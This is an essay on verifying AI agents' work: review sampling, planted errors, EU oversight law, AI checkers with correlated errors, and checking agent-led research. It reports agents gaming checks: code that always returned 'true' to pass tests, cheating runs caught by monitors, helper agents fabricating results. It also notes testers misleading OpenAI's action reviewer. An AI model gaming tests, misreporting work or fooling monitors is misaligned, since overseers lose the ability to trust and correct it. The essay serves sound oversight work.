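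These figures assume that reviewers recognise every fault they look at. The detection rate of a reviewer or check is the share of real faults it finds. If that rate is 60%, finding nothing wrong in 300 records still allows a fault rate of up to about 1.7%, or about 660 records, and the chance of missing the lost records rises to 51%.

### Choosing what to check by risk

Reviewers who check a random sample spend most of their time on ordinary records. Choosing records by risk is better when a few could do most of the harm, when faults probably cluster in a recognisable group, or when even one fault would be unacceptable. The Business Times suggests that banks consider how uncertain each case is, as well as possible harm and reversibility, which also matter when deciding whether to delegate.

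In the database job, records with empty or unusual fields are an obvious group to check. The 150 lost records were the only ones with no date of birth, so looking up any one of them would have revealed the fault. The 1,200 records that the agent logged as duplicates are also worth checking, since a wrong match could remove a customer from the database. A random sample of 300 from all 40,000 records would include only about nine of these. If the company checked a random 300 of the 1,200 and found no faults, it could be 95% confident that at most ten were wrong, provided its reviewers can recognise a wrong match.

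The fault rate in a group chosen by risk is weak evidence about the rate in the rest, so the company should also draw a small random sample from the other records. This might reveal a kind of fault that nobody thought to put on the list. The company needs to keep the two sets of results separate, or the high-risk records will make the whole batch look worse than it is.

### Planting errors to measure the reviewers

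A company can estimate its reviewers' detection rate by planting known errors in the work they check, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its experiment on permission prompts. Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with nine real faults. Their detection rate is 12/20, or 60%. If they also found 60% of the real faults, the work had 9/0.6 = 15 real faults, and six remain.

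This works only if planted and real faults are equally hard to find. They may well not be, because people tend to plant errors they can easily imagine. If reviewers found only 30% of the real faults, there would have been 30, with 21 still undiscovered. Detection can vary even among planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 51% of the planted false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, or 44% of the planted errors overall. It is therefore worth planting several kinds of error and modelling them on faults that agents have made in earlier jobs.

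Small numbers add more uncertainty. With 12 of 20 found, the true detection rate could be from about 36% to 81% at 95% confidence. On that basis alone, between two and 16 real faults could remain. The estimate also covers only the part of the work that the reviewers looked at.

The reviewers should know that the company sometimes plants errors, but not where or when. The company should plant the errors in a copy of the work and keep a list of them that the reviewers can't see. If it plants errors in the only version and then loses the list, the errors become real faults.

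### An order of review

The order in which a reviewer reads things can affect the outcome of the review. People are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own, a bias called anchoring. In one of the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant believed an agent's log that listed three items in a shopping basket, although the basket held only two.

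The following order reduces this risk:

1. *Read the brief and the completion test.* Write down what a correct result would look like and which faults would matter most.
2. *Look at the evidence.* Read the results of the independent tests and the list of changes, and open the end state itself.
3. *Check the riskiest changes first*, while attention is fresh. These include deletions, actions that are hard to reverse, new access rights and changes to existing tests.
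4. *Check a random sample of the rest*, and stop for a break before attention fades.
5. *Read the agent's summary last.* Compare it with the evidence and look for claims that nothing supports.
6. *Accept, reject or ask for more evidence.* One named person makes this decision and records the reason.

In *Own the Outer Loop*, Osmani (2026) wants someone at the last step who can explain what changed, why it was safe and what will happen if they are wrong.

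No experiment has compared this whole sequence with other orders. Leaving the summary until last can also disorient reviewers. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies felt lost when a display showed results without the context of the agent's process. Reviewers can get some of that context from the brief and the approved plan without reading a claim that the work succeeded.

The size of each review matters too. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large changes or changes across many files difficult to review. A team can ask its agents for smaller changes, or limit the number of unreviewed changes and start no new jobs until reviewers have caught up. This is slower, but otherwise unread work accumulates or goes into use without a review.

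### The legal duty in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to intervene in the system's operation or stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

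High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, and systems for listed uses such as hiring, grading exams and assessing people's credit. Software doesn't become high-risk just because it is an agent. Article 14 would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not the database job.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

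Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate or review time. A company could appoint an overseer who, in the words of *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), "sees too little, arrives too late" or has no authority to stop the work. Giving a person the final decision doesn't guarantee a better one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

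## Using a second AI system as the checker

Many teams now ask an AI system to review an agent's work because people can't read all of it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of fixes to agents' code, cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. Finding a fault can also take less computing than doing the work, since one counterexample is enough to reject a change. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automatic code reviewer, which handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025. It found a large share of the serious bugs that developers had already confirmed, using a small fraction of the computing used to write the code.

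A second AI system can serve as an independent check, but it may still make the same mistakes as the agent.

### Rechecking, fresh copies and different models

The table uses the earlier variant of the database illustration, in which the agent's script discarded 150 records without a date of birth.

| Checker | What it shares with the agent | What might happen |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, asked to recheck | The conversation, the model and the agent's own tests | It reruns its tests on the records the script kept, and they pass again. |
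| A fresh copy of the same model | The model, including anything it learned wrongly | It reads the script without the earlier conversation and may question the discarded records. |
| A different model | Probably some training data | It may notice faults that the first model tends to miss, and miss others. |
| Any model with its own tools | Less of the evidence | It counts the old records itself and finds 150 missing. |

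*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rate their own work differently in a fresh conversation than in the one where they produced it. Models wrote repairs for real software problems and rated how likely each repair was to be correct. In a fresh conversation, a randomly chosen correct repair outscored an incorrect one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its repair later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the repair in the same response. The ratings rose mostly for incorrect repairs.

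The bias arose when the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Just telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and longer reasoning didn't reliably remove the bias. A review in a new session is therefore better than asking the same agent to look again more objectively.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found less benefit from a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Reviews in the original session and in a fresh one scored about the same on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. A second round of review in the original session did clearly worse than a review in a fresh session.

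Using a different model as the checker can also do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 tasks and review each other's work. The reviewer could keep or replace the program but couldn't run it. The table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
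|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three that had failed and broke 13 that had worked. Claude's review greatly improved GPT-5.5's programs, but having Claude write them alone cost about half as much and scored slightly higher. If one model is much better at a job, it should probably do the work. A checker that only reports faults can't break a correct result.

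The reviewers in that experiment had to judge by reading. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run code than when it saw only the changed lines.

### Faults that both checkers miss

Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of the faults. The chance that both miss the same fault is

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

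where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same faults. The first term is the chance of a joint miss under independence, and the second is the addition due to shared errors.

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2² = 4% of faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%. In a merge with 100 faults, one checker would leave 20, two independent checkers would leave four, and two correlated checkers would leave 12. With correlated misses, the second checker misses 12 of the 20 faults that got past the first, or 60%, although it misses only 20% of all faults.

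When the checkers have different miss rates, m₁ and m₂, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

In Song's experiment, a fresh copy of Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85 and missed 65. Independent checkers with the same miss rates would have jointly missed about 54. The correlation between their misses was about 0.31.

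Two fresh copies of Claude together found only 64 errors. The mixed pair's advantage may be smaller than this suggests, because Claude's results varied widely. It found 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs. Across combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. The mixed pair also wasn't clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. Song worked alone and used a program to match the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, without checking its accuracy by hand.

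### How similar models' mistakes are

Larger studies suggest that models from different companies share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. The 60% measures how often two wrong answers match, not how often both models are wrong, so it isn't a value for ρ. It matters when a checker compares the agent's answer with its own, because the checker will accept any mistake they share.

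Errors were more alike when the models came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

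Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. All nine AI judges in the study gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

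These studies used older models and mostly exam questions, so neither gives the correlation for two current agents checking a database. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight models that ranked one another's medical answers and their own. Every model, including those whose answers were among the weakest, ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions.

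Self-preference is easy to overestimate. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Comparing several judges' rankings of the same answer, as the medical study did, reduces the risk of overestimating the bias. Written marking criteria don't seem to remove the bias, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found it on coding and health tasks. The bias was stronger when the judge recognised its own output, so hiding which model wrote an answer may not be enough.

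Changing the checking method can help, as can changing the model. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal statements of what a program must do. Two wrong statements were less likely to have the same wrong meaning if the models wrote them in different formal languages. The rate of these matching errors fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. For the database job, a checker could trace each old record number forward instead of rereading the agent's script.

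### AI review in real projects

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Adoption is an imperfect measure of quality, since developers can ignore good advice and follow bad advice. But AI reviewers may focus largely on minor points. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research in which automated reviews of agents' code focused on style more than on deeper problems.

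OpenAI's reviewer is based on the same underlying model as the agent that writes the code. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that the agent had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. However, it found a smaller share of known bugs in the agent's code than in people's code, as would be expected if the reviewer and the agent shared blind spots. But the two sets of code may have differed in other ways, and the test included only bugs that people had already found.

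### What the checker should see

A checker needs the brief, a list of the agent's actions and its own access to the end state, but not the agent's argument that the work succeeded.

Anthropic's automatic screen for risky actions receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results its tools return. The agent's messages could mislead the screen into treating an action as safe, and the tool results could expose it to hostile instructions in a file or web page. In Anthropic's tests, a version that included both did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest such actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

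Because the screen doesn't receive tool results, it can't check where the agent got some details. If the agent tries to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have found the ID in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation to protect the screen from hostile text. Someone checking finished work has more time and can let the checker rerun the query.

For the database job, the company could open a fresh session with a different model and provide:

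- the brief, including the matching rule and completion test;
- the merge script and the list of commands the agent ran;
- read-only access to untouched copies of the old databases, the new table and the duplicate log.

The checker could be asked to list every missing record and every merged pair that breaks the rule, with record numbers and the query that found them. It should also report what it couldn't verify. An employee can then rerun the queries instead of relying on the checker's findings. The checker should see the agent's report only after it has submitted its own list.

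In Song's experiment, reviewers that used a different model scored about as well without seeing the original request as they did with it, or slightly better. But a checker would need the brief to determine that the company wanted separate records for each member of a couple sharing an e-mail address.

### Whether AI can do all the checking

Some teams have stopped requiring human code review. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at StrongDM, a security software company, whose rule is "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Its agents had passed narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true". The team now tests the software against descriptions of how customers would use it, often stored outside the code, and an AI judges how often the software would satisfy those customers. The tests run on copies of outside services such as Slack, so the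 team can try thousands of cases an hour, including dangerous failures.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agents wrote about a million lines of code in five months. Agents do almost all the code review, and human review is optional. People still choose the work, set the acceptance criteria and check the outcomes. Lopopolo warns that the results depend on a great deal of preparation and may not carry over to other projects. Both accounts come from the teams themselves, and neither gives a rate for faults that escaped the checks.

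Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's builder and inspector agents may share blind spots, no matter how many tests they run. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model can't detect errors it makes consistently.

People have blind spots too. The programmers in the earlier experiment found only 39% of silent faults, so the objection doesn't prove that human review would work better. It is strongest when AI judgement is the only evidence, and weaker when the checker runs tests that people wrote or compares the result with an old system. A company can also measure how often the agent and checker fail together.

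Measurement is less useful for deciding who is responsible. Liu and colleagues argue that even perfect AI verification would not provide a person who understands high-stakes work and accepts responsibility for its use. Stanford Law School asks whether the engineers, the model's provider or the seller would be liable if a security system failed because of a fault that no person had seen. A named person could take responsibility for a process without reading every line, but they would need to know how well its checks work and have the authority to stop it.

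### Measuring the checker first

A company can test an AI checker much as it would test human reviewers, by giving it work with known faults. Four precautions make the result more useful:

1. *Use work by the same agent.* Khullar and colleagues found that tests on other authors' work can make a model look better at checking itself than it is. Kim and colleagues also recommend measuring each combination of judge and model separately.
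2. *Include correct work.* *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that AI reviewers tend to criticise correct code and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse.
3. *Count joint misses.* Give every checker the same faults and record which ones all of them miss. Two separate detection rates can't reveal this.
4. *Repeat the test* after any change to the agent, the checker or its instructions.

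OpenAI used both harmless and dangerous cases to test a separate agent that approves or rejects risky actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it approved 99.1% of the real requests it reviewed and rejected 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overreached. Real cases of overreach may be easier or harder to catch than artificial ones. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company doesn't claim that the reviewer guarantees security.

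False alarms matter most when faults are rare. Suppose 24 of the 2,400 duplicates in the illustration are wrong merges, and the checker flags 80% of wrong merges and 5% of correct ones. It will flag about 19 wrong merges and 119 correct ones, so only 14% of its alarms are real. The checker still saves time. At one minute per merge, a person can review the 138 flagged merges in about two and a quarter hours, compared with 40 hours for all 2,400. The checker would miss about five wrong merges.

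## Checking research done by agents

A checker needs something to compare the work with. For the database merge, that is the old records and the brief. A research question has no such reference because its answer isn't known beforehand. An agent's code can run without errors and its calculations can be correct, yet its conclusion can still be wrong because the agent chose an unsuitable comparison or measure.

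Suppose the company in the illustration asks its agent whether the newsletter makes customers spend more. The merged table has 38,800 customers. The agent finds that the 12,000 subscribers spent an average of $92 this year and everyone else $53, so it reports that the newsletter adds $39 per customer. An employee then divides the customers by how much they spent the year before:

| Spending the year before | Subscribers | Their average this year | Other customers | Their average this year |
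|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | $122 | 6,800 | $120 |
| Low | 4,000 | $32 | 20,000 | $30 |
| All | 12,000 | $92 | 26,800 | $53 |

Within each group, subscribers spent only $2 more. Nearly all of the $39 arose because people who already spent a lot were more likely to subscribe. The agent's arithmetic was correct, and anyone who reran its script would get $39 again.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of the same problem in AI safety research. If agents fail to find a solution and everyone knows it, people can keep looking or stop. But if the results look convincing and contain an error that neither people nor agents notice, people will go ahead with false confidence.

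### What OpenAI and Anthropic delegate

AI companies already delegate much of their own research to agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how an employee's work usually changes with experience. New employees carry out tasks someone else has specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. The companies' figures mostly cover the first two kinds of work.

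In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

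The agents still needed a lot of help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. This is a reasonable way to avoid guessing, but it probably excludes many of the tasks that are hardest to check. If agents do worse on those tasks, the published success rates are too high.

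According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated its research and development work on a scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

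The 26% figure describes who does the work and doesn't measure how much of it was correct. Anthropic also has one system that screens every agent action before it takes effect and another that reviews transcripts afterwards. The second flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Both systems look for threats and worrying behaviour, so they would probably not flag an unsuitable comparison in a harmless analysis.

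Both companies measured themselves. Anthropic used its own models to produce ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, which outsiders can't see. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined what Anthropic's earlier February risk report said about automated research and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. It objected to the sample size, questions and framing of a survey on how people used the model, among other things. METR's review doesn't cover the September figures, but they need the same scrutiny. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data comparable to what its employees have.

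Standard capability tests can't fill the gap, because they may not reflect how much work companies really automate (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). Tests on real work are more informative. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). This is consistent with Anthropic's 26%, because an agent can do most of a task under supervision without being good enough to do the job alone.

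### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents handle a whole research project by giving them the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the findings because the papers were unpublished. The researchers who wrote the papers had worked on the questions for months, so they could judge the agents' results in detail.

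One question was about personas, the stable patterns in how a language model behaves, such as a cheerful or cautious manner. The agent had to find out whether researchers could measure and control personas by changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other question was about models that make predictions from tables of data. Their accuracy can fall unnoticed when new data differ from the old data. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy had really fallen, without access to the right answers for the new data.

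Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical problem that needed a person was a bug in the harness, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The researchers also extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked the agents to make their papers easier to read.

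The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6. Their main objections were to the agents' choices:

- *The traits.* The agent seemed to have picked its five main traits by hand, and its results did not extend to a larger set of ten.
- *The measure.* The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait largely by counting typical words. A model could score well by picking up vocabulary.
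- *The conclusion.* The other agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this "a huge leap".
- *The contribution.* The alarm that this agent proposed instead was very close to existing methods. It also did worse on real changes in data than on artificial ones, with a score of 0.60 compared with 0.76, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

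Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. Helper agents did make up or misrepresent results five times, but the main agent noticed each time. The reviewer who gave the lower score praised the paper's honesty about its limitations. Comparing the papers with the transcripts would therefore have revealed little about their central faults.

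An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

The two cases show that this kind of failure can happen even with generous resources, but not how often it does. Even if the two papers were a random sample, two failures in two attempts would be compatible with a success rate as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw many of the same problems, which makes a fault in one harness a less likely explanation.

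The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Newer models may do better. But several objections are about logic, such as the objection to generalizing from a few failed signals to all possible signals, and readers can assess those without trusting the reviewers' taste.

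### Research with a score to improve

Agents did much better in a study where researchers had already turned the question into a set of scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour. These were agreeing with a user's false belief, obeying disguised harmful requests, following instructions hidden in data, seeking power, lying under pressure, making claims that a source doesn't support, showing social bias, violating privacy, exploiting a substitute for the real goal, and hiding uncertainty.

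For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in the two rejected projects. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it and used the score to choose the next one. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

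A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.90 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. To combine the three to five benchmarks for a behaviour, Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, which multiplies n values and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third gets zero, while an ordinary average would give it 53%. This matters because methods the agents had developed against only one benchmark didn't carry over to others.

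The study had several other safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| A separate program scores the trained model, and the agents never see the test questions. | Training a model to recognise the questions |
| A held-out benchmark stays secret from the agents. | Methods that work only on the benchmarks they aim to improve |
| Tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions | Making a model safer by making it less capable |
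| The agent writes up its method before seeing the result and can't change the text afterwards. | Inventing a justification that fits the result |
| AI monitors compare the code with the write-up and the rules. | Forbidden data and undisclosed steps |
| Another AI tests the trained model in conversations of up to five turns. | Improvements that appear only in benchmarks |

For all ten behaviours, the method with the best score also improved the model on the held-out benchmark. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In the conversations, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

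The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 agent transcripts (2.4%), and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate a benchmark or hid a step that broke the rules. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of the cheating, because the model's reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

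Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and each researcher had up to eight hours to develop one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could try repeatedly, while the researchers couldn't see a result and improve their ideas. The agents' result for each behaviour is also the best of roughly 150 scores, some of which were high by luck. As an invented example, suppose 150 methods are equally good and chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The highest score will then overstate that method's quality by about five points on average.

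Anthropic's summary makes the agents' lead over human researchers look larger for lying under pressure. It says the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, but the 85% is an average of the best results from several runs, while the 20% is an average of six people's single proposals. Anthropic also compares the best method from each side, and there Claude did only 20% better.

The experiment is still good evidence that agents can search quickly for methods when a trustworthy score exists. It provides much less evidence about research in which somebody first has to decide what to measure. People had already made that decision when they built the benchmarks, and Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. The version of the study on Anthropic's research blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The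 other title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which fits the evidence better.

### Proof checking

Mathematics offers a very strong check even when nobody knows the answer beforehand. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Somebody writes the theorem and its definitions in that language, the agent writes a proof, and a small part of Lean verifies that each step follows from the rules. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems for research, classes proof assistants as sound verifiers because their verdict doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

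Lean establishes that the proof follows from the formal statement. It can't tell whether that statement says what the mathematician meant. Suppose an agent has to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A correct formal statement would be:

*For every number n, there is a number p greater than n such that p is prime and p + 2 is prime.*

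The agent writes this instead:

*For every number n, there is a number p greater than n such that, if p is prime, then p + 2 is prime.*

The second statement is trivial. For any n, the agent can choose an even number greater than both n and 2. That number isn't prime, so the "if" condition never applies and the statement counts as true. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, but that proof would establish nothing about twin primes.

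A person therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. They should also check what the proof assumes. Lean lets an author mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", or add a claim as an axiom without proving it. A built-in command reveals both by listing the axioms a theorem depends on.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, a mathematician can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the text; otherwise, they have to check the argument itself. In either case, they have to judge whether the result is new and worth knowing, so the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of what the model achieved.

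### A procedure for checking research

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, because its conclusions depend on data and on choices about how to use it. The procedure below combines several weaker checks, with examples from the newsletter question.

1. *Fix the analysis in advance.* Before the agent sees the results, write down the question, the data, the comparison and the main figure, as well as what result would count against the expected answer. For the newsletter, the plan might compare customers who spent similar amounts the year before. If the agent needs to explore first, let it use half of the customers and keep the other half for one final analysis. Have it record every analysis it tries, so that a reader can tell whether the reported one was the only attempt or the best of 150.

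2. *Keep the raw data and code.* As with the merge, keep an untouched copy of the data out of the agent's reach. Also keep the scripts, the software versions, the failed attempts and the seeds, which are the starting values for any random choices. Published systems often leave some of this out. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or records needed to reproduce a run.

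3. *Rerun everything from the start.* As with the merge script, begin with the raw data on another computer. If chance affects the result, use several new seeds to find out whether the first run was lucky. A rerun won't reveal a bad choice. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues supplied code to reproduce their results, and the reviewers' objections would still apply if every number came out the same.

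4. *Recompute the main figure by another route.* An employee could calculate customers' spending from the bank's payment records instead of the order table, which would reveal missing or double-counted orders. They could also match each subscriber with a non-subscriber who spent the same amount the year before. If one method gives $39 and another $2, the company should find out why before it uses either figure. A second AI system can do the calculation, but it should start from the question and the raw data, and it may still share the first one's errors.

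5. *Have an expert judge the choices.* Give the expert the question, the data and a list of the agent's choices before showing them the conclusion. The list should cover which data the agent left out, how it measured the outcome and what it compared. For each choice, the expert can ask whether a reasonable alternative would change the answer, and the agent can then run the most important alternatives.

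The expert should also read the plan from step 1, because an analysis fixed in advance can still be a poor one. An AI reviewer can help by listing possible objections, but the experience of Kirgis and colleagues suggests that a person should decide which ones matter.

Expert review is the most expensive part of the procedure. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because each review took days of an expert's time. A company can reserve it for results that would change an important decision. If the newsletter costs almost nothing and nobody plans to change it, the first four steps may be enough.

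If the company is thinking of spending much more on the newsletter, the expert will probably recommend an experiment. The company could choose 6,000 of its 12,000 subscribers at random, stop sending them the newsletter for three months and compare the two halves' spending. Because the choice is random, the two groups' spending habits should be similar at the start. The company should choose the names itself and decide how to compare the groups before the agent sees any of the new orders.
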